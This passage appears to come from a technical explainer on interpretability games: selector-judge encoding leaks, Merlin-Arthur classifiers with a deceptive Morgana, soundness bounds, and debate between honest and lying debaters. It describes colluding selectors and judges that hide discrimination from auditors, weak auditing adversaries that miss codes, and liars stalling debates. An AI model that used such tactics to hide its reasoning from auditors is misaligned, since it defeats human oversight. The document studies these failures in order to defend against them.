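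In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the judge more directly by training an attacker, a second selector that tries to pick words from each review that make the judge give the wrong class. For example, if the judge treats full stops as positive, the attacker can show it a full stop from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary extract-and-classify models. In some of these cases, the words may really have supported the class the judge gave, because a review can contain both praise and criticism.

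High accuracy was also a poor sign that the extracts were sensible. On hotel reviews about service, the ordinary model was right 97.5% of the time, but its extracts scored only 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with the words people had marked as relevant.

### Retraining on selected pixels

A judge can also learn a selector's habits when the two never trained together. This affects the retraining experiments in *Overinterpretation*, where Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the pixels that backward selection had picked for an earlier network. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse the general problem. Write C for the class, M for the positions of the visible pixels, x′ for the masked image and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

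I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the visible values add once the positions are known. The second is what the positions reveal by themselves. The third is the part of the position information that can't be read off the masked image. If the filler is easy to recognise, the image shows exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is zero and the retrained network can use everything the positions reveal.

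In their example, the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If a program removes the pixels on the object, the location of the hole reveals the class. Rong and colleagues report that popular methods for ranking pixels leak a significant amount of class information in this way on real data. They propose filling each hole with noisy estimates of the missing pixels so that a network can't easily find it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) describes the same leak and replaces the removed pixels with those from a clean copy of the image.

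Carter and colleagues replaced each hidden pixel with that pixel's average value, which few real pixels match exactly, so the positions of the kept pixels were almost fully visible. Backward selection had kept the pixels that best supported the first network's prediction, so their arrangement may reveal that prediction. This would explain why a ResNet20 did better on pixels selected by a more accurate ResNet18 than on whole photographs. This explanation is an inference. Jethani and colleagues and Rong and colleagues both warn that retraining can pick up such leaks, but neither group tested these subsets. A direct test would train a network on the positions alone, with every visible pixel white and every hidden one black. Accuracy well above 10% would show that the positions give away the class.

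*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that hiding part of an input can't improve an ideal judge's predictions if the selector uses only the input. If the selector also has access to the true class, its subsets can predict that class better than the whole input does. Backward selection didn't need the true class, so it couldn't have added any information to the photographs. But ResNet20 isn't an ideal judge, and the ResNet18 may have done part of the classification for it.

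### Keeping the judge from learning the code

A judge that never trains on the selector's choices can't learn what they signal. The simplest such judge is fixed and has been trained only on whole inputs, so the position of a grey pixel would not help it. However, masked inputs are unlike the ones it was trained on, as they were for the networks in *Overinterpretation*.

Training the judge on random subsets of features, as REAL-X does, makes it familiar with masked inputs. In Jethani and colleagues' tests with artificial data, one feature determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X always revealed that feature, while the other programs revealed it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists also ranked the programs' selections for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best program averaged 2.29. Training the judge before the selector or at the same time made little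 difference.

This protects the judge from codes, but it doesn't stop the selector from encoding. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch in the animal pictures, it always showed the animal that determined the label and hid the colour. Training is also demanding, because the judge has to predict well from any subset of the features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

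Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep the joint training but disguise the gaps by filling them with values drawn at random from the data. They illustrate the problem with a fixed filler using an ice cream shop that makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If the filler is 0, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the judge learns that 0 means sales. The temperature then appears unimportant on exactly those days. With random filler in the cats and dogs example, the judge could no longer distinguish the real pixel from the others, and the code would fail. The draws ignore how features depend on one another, so a judge could in principle detect implausible combinations, but Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

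Yu and colleagues add an opponent that tries to predict the class from the words left out, and they reward the selector when the opponent fails. For the selector that first predicted the class, this reduced the opponent's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6% and lowered the judge's accuracy by less than two points. But the method can't detect the problem with the selector in the coin example, because the coins left out contain no information about the class and the opponent could only guess.

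Liu and colleagues train the selector and judge against their attacker, which keeps looking for extracts that mislead the judge. The judge learns to treat those extracts as uninformative. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about what guessing would give. On beer reviews, the overlap between the extracts and the words people had marked was higher than the ordinary model's in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. For hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell by half a point.

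## Testing the judge with an honest and a deceptive selector

Liu and colleagues used an attacker to train a better judge. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker's success rate also sets a lower limit on how informative an honest selector's features are about the true class.

The design has three programs, named after a type of proof system in complexity theory. Merlin, the honest selector, receives the whole input and reveals a few features meant to lead the judge to the true class. Morgana, the deceptive selector, reveals features of the same input meant to lead the judge to a wrong class. Arthur, the judge, receives one revealed subset at a time, with no indication of which selector chose it, and outputs a class or "don't know".

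Completeness is the share of inputs for which Arthur names the true class from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share for which Arthur does not name a wrong class from Morgana's features. Answering "don't know" lowers completeness but not soundness, so an Arthur that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness and zero completeness. Anyone with a labelled test set can measure both.

### How Morgana breaks a private code

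Suppose sea and sky are equally common in photographs of boats and of islands. Merlin and Arthur can still use them as a code, like the grey pixels in the cat and dog photographs, with a patch of sea for "boat" and a patch of sky for "island".

This code fails once Morgana takes part. Boat pictures also contain sky, so Morgana reveals sky from a boat picture and Arthur answers "island". Since either selector could have sent a given patch, Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can then no longer use these patches and has to switch to features that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

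Wäldchen and colleagues observed both outcomes with the MNIST digits 1 to 5. When they trained Arthur with Merlin alone, Arthur made few errors even when the revealed pixels held little information about the digit. When they added Morgana and kept the soundness error below 5%, this unexplained accuracy disappeared, and Arthur made more errors when few pixels were visible, as expected of a judge that isn't relying on a code.

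Similar games were studied before the work of Wäldchen and colleagues. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained selectors to find evidence in a text for any given label, true or false. They proved that the best strategy is to pick informative features, but the proof assumes that the players are perfect, that features are statistically independent, and that selectors pick features one at a time without regard to context. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave these games their usual name in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* and studied when they settle into perfect completeness and soundness. This requires a perfect strategy, which doesn't exist for many tasks if the selector can reveal only a few features. Wäldchen and colleagues instead ask what follows from the error rates of imperfect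 programs.

### What small errors prove

The goal is to bound Merlin's average precision. Suppose we draw a random input, Merlin reveals some of its features, and we then draw a second random input that contains the same features. Average precision is the probability that the two inputs have the same true class. Unlike an anchor's precision, it concerns the true class and doesn't use a sampler to fill in the hidden features. If two classes are equally common, features that carry no information about the class have an average precision of 1/2, and features that determine the class have an average precision of 1.

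Measuring this directly requires many inputs that share the same revealed features, but in complex data, a set of features large enough to indicate the class hardly ever occurs twice. Completeness and soundness can be measured without such repeats.

The first theorem assumes two classes and a Morgana that finds a misleading subset whenever one exists. Say that Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's features don't lead to the true class or Morgana's lead to the wrong one. For a fixed Merlin, let

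εM = the smallest probability of failure that any Arthur can achieve against the best Morgana.

Then there is a set of inputs with total probability at least 1 − εM on which Merlin's average precision is exactly 1.

The proof removes every input on which the best Arthur fails. If a boat picture and an island picture both remained, and both contained the features Merlin reveals from the boat picture, Arthur would answer "boat" to those features, since he doesn't fail on the boat picture. But then Morgana could fool him by revealing the same features from the island picture, so the island picture would have been removed.

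Even if Arthur fails on 1% of inputs, Merlin's average precision over all inputs may not be close to 99%. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a dataset of 14 images.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Six images | one fish each, all different | one fruit each, all different |
| One image | all six fruits | all six fish |

Merlin reveals one item per image, choosing a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can. Arthur answers "first class" to any fish and "second class" to any fruit. This works for 12 of the 14 images. It fails for the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where Morgana can find a misleading item, so Arthur's error rate is 1/7 with either selector. But each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so knowing that an image contains a particular fish leaves both classes equally likely. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead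 of six of each, both error rates would fall to 1%, but the revealed items would be just as uninformative.

The theorem still holds, because each item belongs to a single class once the two crowded images are removed. The opponent that Yu and colleagues used fails on the same dataset, because it predicts the class from whatever Merlin leaves out, and in 12 of the images Merlin leaves out nothing.

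### The bound for imperfect players

The trouble in this dataset comes from a set of features that is crowded into a few inputs of one class and spread over many inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ. For a set of features F and one feature z in it, they compare two shares:

κ(z, F) = P(z occurs | second class, some feature of F occurs) / P(z occurs | first class, some feature of F occurs).

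Among first-class images with any fish, a given fish occurs in one of six. Only one second-class image contains any fish, and the given fish is in it, so the ratio is 6. To compute κ for a whole dataset, we start with a set of features F and find the largest ratio among the features of F in each first-class input. We average these ratios over the first-class inputs that contain any feature of F, and choose the F with the highest average. We then repeat the calculation with the classes swapped, and κ is the larger of the two results. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6.

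The bound needs four more quantities:

- εc, the completeness error, is the share of inputs for which Merlin's features don't lead Arthur to the true class.
- εs, the soundness error, is the share for which Morgana's features lead Arthur to the wrong class. Both errors refer to whichever class has the higher share.
- B, the class imbalance, is the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one.
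- α, the relative success rate, compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully for, say, "boat". It is the rate at which Morgana gets the answer "boat" from such island pictures, divided by the rate at which Merlin gets it from such boat pictures. If the two classes give different values, α is the lower one.

The second theorem then states that

average precision ≥ 1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB)).

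The argument for balanced classes starts with all the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a picture shows a boat. At least 1 − εc of the boat pictures contain one of these features. Only about εs/α of the island pictures can contain one, or Morgana would fool Arthur more often than she does. As a group, the features are a good sign of a boat. A single feature can be a worse sign than the group, but on average by no more than a factor of κ, so the odds of an island against a boat are at most κεs/α to 1 − εc. Converting these odds to a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The separate εc term accounts for the pictures on which Merlin fails.

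With εc = 0.05, εs = 0.02 and α = B = 1, the guaranteed average precision is about 0.93 if κ is 1, 0.78 if κ is 10 and 0.27 if κ is 100. Useless features would score 0.5, so the guarantee tells us nothing useful once κ reaches about 39. A weak Morgana also lowers the bound, and an α of 0.1 lowers it exactly as much as a κ of 10. In the fish and fruit example, the formula gives 0.36, a little below the true value of 0.5.

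An average precision of 0.93 implies that Merlin reveals features with a precision of 0.75 or more for at least 72% of inputs. A judge looking at one revealed subset can't tell whether its precision is that high. The measured errors are also estimates from a finite test set. With 10,000 test inputs in each class, the true errors could be about 1.5 percentage points higher, at 95% confidence. If κ is 10, allowing for this lowers the guarantee from 0.78 to 0.66.

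Wäldchen and colleagues also show that a bound of this kind would need stronger assumptions in debate, where the judge sees both sides' features together.

### Hiding the use of sex in hiring decisions

One experiment tested whether Merlin and Arthur could discriminate in secret. Wäldchen and colleagues used census records with 12 features per person, including sex, and trained Arthur to accept only men. Merlin could reveal one feature per person. The researchers then penalized Merlin for revealing sex, as an employer might to hide the real reason for a decision.

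| Soundness required | Penalty for revealing sex | What Merlin revealed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | high |
| yes | 3.5 | sex | high |
| yes | 10 | other features | 45% |
| yes, with two more features available | 10 | mostly "relationship" | 71% |

In the first row, Merlin and Arthur used a code in which Merlin's choice to reveal education or working hours indicated the person's sex, regardless of the values. Morgana could have exploited this code by swapping the two features. When Wäldchen and colleagues required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin and Arthur could no longer use it. Under the smaller penalty, Merlin accepted the penalty and revealed sex directly. Under the larger penalty, completeness fell to 45%.

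They regard 45% as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination had stopped, which seems too strong. A coin flip would be wrong about half the time, but Arthur could answer "don't know" instead of guessing. If Morgana could mislead Arthur about at most a tenth of the people, Merlin's features presumably misled him no more often, and he was still right about nearly half. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the other features carry information about sex. An ordinary network predicted sex from those features alone with 75% accuracy.

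The last row adds marital status and "relationship", a person's role in the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Merlin could avoid showing sex and still convey it honestly through a nearly equivalent feature. An auditor who saw "relationship" revealed repeatedly would at least know what to ask about.

For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same task with an extra incentive to hide the role of sex from six popular explanation methods, one network per method. The networks were about 98% accurate, so they clearly used sex, but none of the explanations gave it much weight.

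### Checking the bound on digits

For the MNIST digit pairs 2 and 4 or 6 and 9, the revealed pixels recur often enough to estimate average precision directly. For example, 13 images in the dataset contained the pixels that Merlin revealed from one 4, and all 13 were 4s. The pixels revealed from one 2 appeared in 16 images, all of them 2s.

Wäldchen and colleagues compared these estimates with the bound, assuming that κ and α don't matter much. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could reveal many pixels, but it fell sharply when he could reveal only a few. With few pixels, Arthur tended to classify one digit well at the expense of the other. Because εc refers to the worse class, the bound became very low even though the revealed pixels were still informative.

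Merlin and Morgana could each choose pixels with a trained network or with a program that searches for the best pixels in each image separately. The bound was tightest when both used the same method. It was too pessimistic when Merlin used a network and Morgana used a search, because Merlin had to rely on what it had learned from the training images while Morgana could work on each test image directly.

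In every test the bound stayed below the measured precision, which Wäldchen and colleagues take as evidence that κ and α were harmless. This evidence is limited because MNIST could have a very large κ that Merlin didn't exploit, and because the tests used small networks on two easy pairs of digits.

### Can anyone exploit a large κ?

Nobody has a practical way to measure κ for real data, because its definition involves every possible set of features. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of different features that one input contains. If Merlin has to reveal a square patch of fixed size from an MNIST digit, κ is at most 784, because the image contains at most that many patches. With κ = 784 and εc = 0.05, a guarantee of 0.9 would require Morgana to succeed on fewer than one image in 15,000, and MNIST's 10,000 test images are too few to confirm a rate that low. If Merlin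 can reveal any set of pixels, the limit is 2^784, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

Alternatively, one can argue that a large κ would be hard to exploit. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) considers a Merlin and an Arthur that collude to use features with the lowest possible average precision while keeping completeness and soundness high enough to satisfy an auditor. Wäldchen proves that finding the best such strategy is NP-hard.

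The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. Each point becomes an island picture and each link becomes two boat pictures. Both boat pictures contain an honest feature that occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1. They also contain a second feature that occurs in the two island pictures at the ends of the link, so its precision is only 1/2. Merlin wants to reveal the second feature as often as possible, but revealing it for a link lets Morgana fool Arthur on both islands. If the auditor tolerates k such islands, Merlin's best plan is to pick the k points with the most links among them, which is the original problem.

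So unless P = NP, no efficient program can find the most deceptive strategy for every dataset. Wäldchen also uses the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find unusually dense parts of random networks. If the conjecture is true, no efficient program can always find a strategy within a factor much smaller than m^(1/8) of the most deceptive one, where m is the number of available features. This factor grows slowly with m and is about 5.6 for a million features, ignoring constants.

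As Wäldchen acknowledges, this doesn't rule out deception. The result concerns the hardest datasets, and problems that are hard in the worst case, such as classification, are often manageable in practice. In the fish and fruit dataset, the deceptive strategy is obvious. Wäldchen still concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative", but that would require the problem to be hard on typical datasets, which the proof doesn't establish. A more practical obstacle to deception is that Merlin and Arthur learn their strategy from training data and have to use it on new inputs, where an elaborate code fitted to particular training images would fail.

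### Morgana has to be strong enough

A high soundness score can also mean that Morgana searches poorly. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which no practical Morgana would search well enough. Each image in the first class has k bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed number s, and its other pixels are blank. Each of these images has a partner in the second class with the same k bright pixels and many more.

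Merlin reveals all k bright pixels of a first-class image, or any k + 1 bright pixels of a second-class image. Arthur answers "first class" if the revealed values add up to s, "second class" if there are k + 1 revealed pixels, and "don't know" otherwise. Arthur is always right. But the pixels Merlin reveals from a first-class image also occur in its partner, so they carry no information about the class.

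To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels in the partner image that add up to s. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so any Morgana that runs in reasonable time would mostly fail. The measured soundness would then be nearly perfect, and α would be close to zero. *Interactive Classification 4*, a blog post on the theory, suggests that Merlin and Morgana should perform about equally well if they run the same algorithm. That is plausible for ordinary data, but in this example Morgana's task is much harder than Merlin's, because Merlin only has to pick out the bright pixels.

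This limits what an audit can establish. Wäldchen and colleagues propose that the law could require classifiers used for decisions such as hiring to have high completeness and soundness, and that auditors would test soundness with their own Morgana. If the company's Merlin searches better than the auditor's Morgana, the test may miss a code. For small tables, the auditor can try every selection, since there are only 3,432 ways to reveal seven of 14 features. Images have too many possible selections for an exhaustive search.

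### Informative features can still be spurious

The game prevents Merlin and Arthur from inventing correlations, but they can still use a misleading one that has no exceptions in the data, because Morgana can reveal only what real inputs contain. For example, some horse photographs include a line of text crediting the source. If only horse pictures carry that text, Morgana can never show it for another class, and Arthur can treat it as proof of a horse with perfect soundness.

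Wäldchen and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing the test data from the world it is meant to represent. If the conditions of the bound hold, most features Merlin reveals are either informative in the world or misrepresented in the dataset. An odd choice of feature is therefore a clue to where the data may be biased. For example, if Merlin keeps proving "boat" with a patch of water, the dataset probably has too few pictures of water without boats.

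### Revealing concepts instead of pixels

These experiments used small networks and simple data. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to larger image collections by changing what the selectors reveal. For photographs, CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, scores how well each image matches 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each reveal 32 of these scores, and Arthur decides from the revealed scores alone. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, another program extracts properties of the objects, and the selectors reveal 12 of these properties.

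| Dataset | Ordinary network, accuracy | Pixels revealed, completeness / soundness | Concepts revealed, completeness / soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, COCOLogic has photographs sorted by logical rules about their contents, and CLEVR-Hans7 has the computer-generated scenes. Revealing pixels worked only on CLEVR-Hans7. On the photographs, Arthur was seldom fooled, mostly because it seldom gave a useful answer. Revealing concepts kept soundness high and raised completeness to between 67% and 83%. On ImageNet, completeness was still 56% with only four concepts per image.

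The comparison somewhat favors concept scores over pixels. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version of Merlin could reveal just 32 of 1,024 pixels, whereas a large model computes each concept score from the entire image. The revealed scores are therefore not part of the image, as revealed pixels are. A person can check a revealed pixel against the original, but has to trust CLIP's score for how closely a picture matches "rodeo".

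When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without Morgana, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Giving Morgana even a small weight in training restored soundness to nearly its usual level. An Arthur that does well with an honest selector can therefore be very easy to fool, and measuring only its accuracy would not reveal this.

The revealed concepts often make sense, but they don't always name the object being classified. For pictures of cowboy hats, Merlin most often revealed "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". A rodeo is good evidence of a cowboy hat, though a picture of boots at a rodeo might not contain one. Turan and colleagues chose this class as an illustration and note that the quality varies across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

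They also tested the method on scenes with planted shortcuts, such as grey cubes that accompany one class in the training data but not in the test data. When every training image had the shortcut, the game gave no consistent protection. On the three-class version, test accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 95.0% for a similar model trained without Morgana. On the seven-class version, it was 92.2% with Morgana and 90.7% without. After 105 clean images were added, 1% of the training data, the three-class accuracies were 97.1% with Morgana and 94.8% without. This fits the theory, since the clean images contained the exceptions that Morgana needs.

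None of these figures comes with a guaranteed precision. Turan and colleagues say that κ and α generally can't be estimated from data, and that their soundness scores apply only to the particular Morgana they trained. With CLIP, precision can't be measured either, because two photographs almost never have the same 32 scores. Turan and colleagues therefore use the theory to motivate the method and don't compute the bound.

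### Sentences as features

Similar games now exist for language models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve a problem and others explain the answer. A faithful translator turns the solver's answer into a proof that a verifier can check, while a sneaky translator, which knows the true answer, writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. The paper's theorem links completeness and soundness to an equilibrium of the game. Like the work of Anil and colleagues, it therefore describes ideal players and gives no figure for imperfect ones.

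Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* stays closer to the original design. Arthur is a language model that answers questions about a document, and the features are the document's sentences. In one example, a buyer reports a defect 15 working days after finding it, but a clause in the contract allows only 10. Merlin keeps that clause and hides less relevant ones. Morgana hides it and leaves one requiring written notice, which the buyer gave. Arthur should answer "no, too late" when given Merlin's selection and decline to answer when given Morgana's.

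Soundness is stricter here than in the image experiments. Arthur has to decline to answer whenever Morgana has removed the evidence, and even a correct answer counts as a failure, because the model must have got it from memory or by guessing. A program chooses the sentences by hiding each one in turn and measuring how far Arthur's probability of the correct answer falls. Merlin keeps the sentences that matter most, and Morgana hides them.

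The two error rates together give a grounding score, a lower limit on how much of the answer came from the document. If the combined error rate is e, the score is 1 minus the binary entropy of e. An error rate of 5% gives a score of 0.71, and 10% gives 0.53. On five question-answering benchmarks, training with Merlin and Morgana reduced wrong answers to questions with insufficient evidence by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with standard training, and raised the grounding score by up to 0.38.

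Parcalabescu argues that an imperfect choice of sentences only makes the score more cautious, but it could also make soundness look better than it is. The score is more cautious when Morgana accidentally leaves the deciding sentence in place, because Arthur's correct answer then counts against the score. If two sentences both state the deadline, for instance, hiding either one alone changes little, and the program may rank both as unimportant. But if Morgana removed the evidence and missed the most misleading selection of what remains, soundness would look too good, for the same reason that a low α weakens the bound for images.

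## When revealing features in a debate favours the truth

Arthur judged one selector's features at a time. In a debate, the judge sees what both sides reveal, and each side can respond to the other. Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". When debaters can only reveal features, the argument for that claim is roughly that the true claim wins for three reasons. Debaters can't fake the values they reveal. The judge draws the right conclusion from those values, even though the debaters chose them to persuade. The honest debater can answer whatever the liar reveals before the turns run out.

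Debaters can fairly easily be kept from faking values. The judge must be able to see the evidence at some point, and Irving and colleagues note that you can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. But if a debater misstates a pixel, the opponent can object, and the judge needs to check only that pixel to penalise the liar. Kovařík and Carey therefore assume that debaters report values truthfully, which is a safer assumption than the other premises.

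### A model of feature debate

Kovařík and Carey describe a world as a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is a function f of those features, and its answer is also between 0 and 1. Here f gives the true answer, not a classifier's output, so a subset that fixes f settles the truth. Both debaters see every feature. They state their answers, a1 and a2, and a random draw decides who starts. Then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge knows f and how common each world is, ignores who chose the features, and calculates

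f̂ = the average of f over all worlds that match the revealed values.

The first debater scores |f̂ − a2| − |f̂ − a1| and the second scores the negative of that, so each is rewarded for being closer than the opponent to the judge's final estimate.

The debater with the higher answer tries to push the estimate f̂ up, and the other tries to push it down. Let L be the final estimate under best play when the downward debater goes last, and H the final estimate when the upward debater goes last. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between L and H. Honesty is therefore the only best policy when L and H both equal the true answer.

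Revealing features favours the truth whenever f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. For yes/no questions, the honest debater only has to reveal a subset that fixes the value of f in this particular world. The earlier example, (x1 AND x2) OR x3, depends on three features, but two turns each are enough, since no input needs more than two features to fix the answer.

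### One turn too few

If each debater has N turns and there are N + 1 relevant features, the judge's final estimate can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the question is whether ten particular black-or-white pixels are all black, and they are. The honest debater has to reveal all ten to prove it, while the liar can reveal pixels elsewhere. If black and white are equally likely, the judge's estimate is 1/32 after five black pixels and 1/2 after nine. The error is larger if brightness can take any value from 0 to 1 and the question is whether all ten pixels equal exactly 1. Then the estimate stays at 0 until the tenth pixel is revealed, so a debate with nine turns each ends at 0 when the truth is 1. If one pixel had been different, the honest debater could have proved it in one turn. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

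Now suppose the question is whether the number of black pixels among the ten is odd, which is the XOR function. With black and white equally likely, the estimate is 1/2 until all ten are visible. Either debater can keep it there by revealing pixels elsewhere, so with nine turns each the best answer is 1/2, and the error is 1/2 in every world.

If black pixels are rare, the judge becomes confident but keeps changing sides, so whoever speaks last can choose the verdict. Suppose each of the ten pixels had a 1% chance of being black, and all ten are black. After seeing one of them, the judge is 92% sure that the number of black pixels is odd. After seeing two, the judge is 93% sure that it is even.

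Kovařík and Carey also show how a liar can stall. They take a question that the debaters could otherwise settle and add two features, a "problem" and a "fix". If the problem feature is exactly 1, the answer becomes 0 unless the fix feature is also exactly 1. Both values are so unlikely that the judge ignores them at first. Once the liar reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one turn by the liar.

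Running the debate in both orders can reveal some of these failures. If the order changes the final estimate a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, since the worst of the best answers is off by at least half the gap between L and H. This test would detect the judge who keeps changing sides, but not the failure on the question about ten black pixels, where the liar wins in either order.

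### When evidence adds up

The prospects are better if the features are independent pieces of evidence about some hidden fact X, like the answers of separate people to a questionnaire. Each revealed value then multiplies the odds of X by

P(value | X is true) / P(value | X is false),

so the logarithms of these ratios add up. The final log-odds are the prior log-odds, plus the strength of the features one side reveals for X, minus the strength of those the other side reveals against it. Each debater should reveal their strongest features, the order of speaking makes no difference, and there is a single best answer. The error, in log-odds, is the difference between the evidence that each side had left over.

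The features left unrevealed can still reverse the verdict when one side has a few strong features and the other has many weak ones. Suppose the odds of X start out even, three features each multiply them by 8, and twelve features each halve them. Together, the fifteen features make the odds 8 to 1 against X. But with three turns each, one debater multiplies the odds by 512 and the other divides them by 8, leaving them at 64 to 1 in favour of X. The debate favours the correct side only if each debater has at least ten turns.

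If both debaters reveal their strongest features first, the judge can at least see the danger, because each side's remaining features are no stronger than the last one it revealed. A judge who knows that only fifteen features matter can work out that the hidden ones could halve the odds up to nine more times, taking them from 64 to 1 in favour to 8 to 1 against.

Kovařík and Carey prove another favourable result for questions where the features' importance falls off quickly. Suppose changing feature i can change the answer by at most C/2^i, for some constant C, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. After N turns each, the error is at most C/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. With 100 turns each, that is C/1024. Pixels have no such fixed order of importance, so the result has little bearing on images.

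### A judge who allows for selection

The liar wins the argument about ten black pixels only because the judge ignores who chose the evidence. A more careful judge would reason that the liar can see all ten pixels and would have revealed a white one if there were any. If the liar's first pixel is outside the ten, this judge can conclude that all ten are black, and the honest debater needs to add almost nothing.

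The economists Grossman and Milgrom worked out this kind of reasoning in separate papers in 1981. Imagine used cars worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, all equally common, and sellers who can show a free and reliable inspection report. If nobody showed one, buyers would pay the average, $5,500. Sellers of cars worth $6,000 or more would get a better price by showing the report. The remaining cars are worth $3,000 on average, so sellers of $4,000 and $5,000 cars show theirs too. This "unravelling" continues until only sellers of $1,000 cars have nothing to gain from showing the report. Buyers end up knowing every car's value, even though each seller cares only about the price.

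The argument assumes that buyers know the seller has a report, that showing it costs nothing, and that it can prove the car's whole value. A debater who can reveal only four pixels doesn't meet the last condition. They must leave the other 780 hidden, so the judge can't assume that a hidden pixel is unfavourable.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study how a listener can judge a debate after hearing only a small part of the evidence. Each of five aspects of a question favours one of two debaters, and the debater favoured by at least three should win. The 32 possible cases have equal weight. The debaters know which case holds, but they can reveal only aspects that favour them, and the listener hears only two aspects in total.

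If each debater reveals one aspect, a listener who ignores selection sees one point for each side and has to guess. That gives an average of 15 wrong verdicts in the 32 cases (the other two are the ones where a debater has nothing to show). Glazer and Rubinstein found a rule that gives only three:

| First debater reveals | Second debater wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
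| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first debater reveals aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3. The second debater would have won by revealing aspect 2, so the listener infers that aspect 2 also favours the first debater. Two aspects now favour the first debater, one favours the second, and two are unknown, so the first debater is right with probability 3/4. The rule fails in three cases. The first debater wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour them, and wrongly loses when exactly 1, 3 and 5 do.

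No rule with two revealed aspects does better under these restrictions. The best rule gives four errors if one debater reveals both aspects, and five if the debaters reveal one each at the same time. Accepting any two aspects from a single speaker gives ten.

Under the best rule, the strength of a reply depends on what it answers, even though all five aspects count equally towards the right verdict. For example, the first debater wins by revealing aspect 1 if the second replies with aspect 3, but also wins by revealing aspect 3 if the second replies with aspect 1.

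People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to argue that one television channel was better than another, using expert reports that each covered a different weekday. The opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and the students could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of the 58 students chose Wednesday's, although both were equally relevant. Choosing Thursday's might look like an admission that Wednesday's favours the opponent.

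These inferences work only if the listener is right about how the debaters choose. The same game has another equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural. In it, the first debater reveals the first aspect in their favour, and the second replies with the next aspect on their own side. The listener draws the inferences that fit these strategies and is still wrong in seven cases. For a real image, a judge would have to know how two capable programs pick pixels, which is much harder than knowing a table with five rows.

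### Claims that one feature can refute

Much of the difficulty disappears if debaters can also make claims. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a version in which the first debater lists three aspects as favourable, and the second wins by showing that one of them isn't. The verdict is then always right, and the listener checks at most one aspect. The same idea works for the question of whether the number of black pixels is odd. The first debater has to state the colour of all ten pixels. If their answer is wrong, at least one of those colours is wrong too, and the opponent reveals that pixel.

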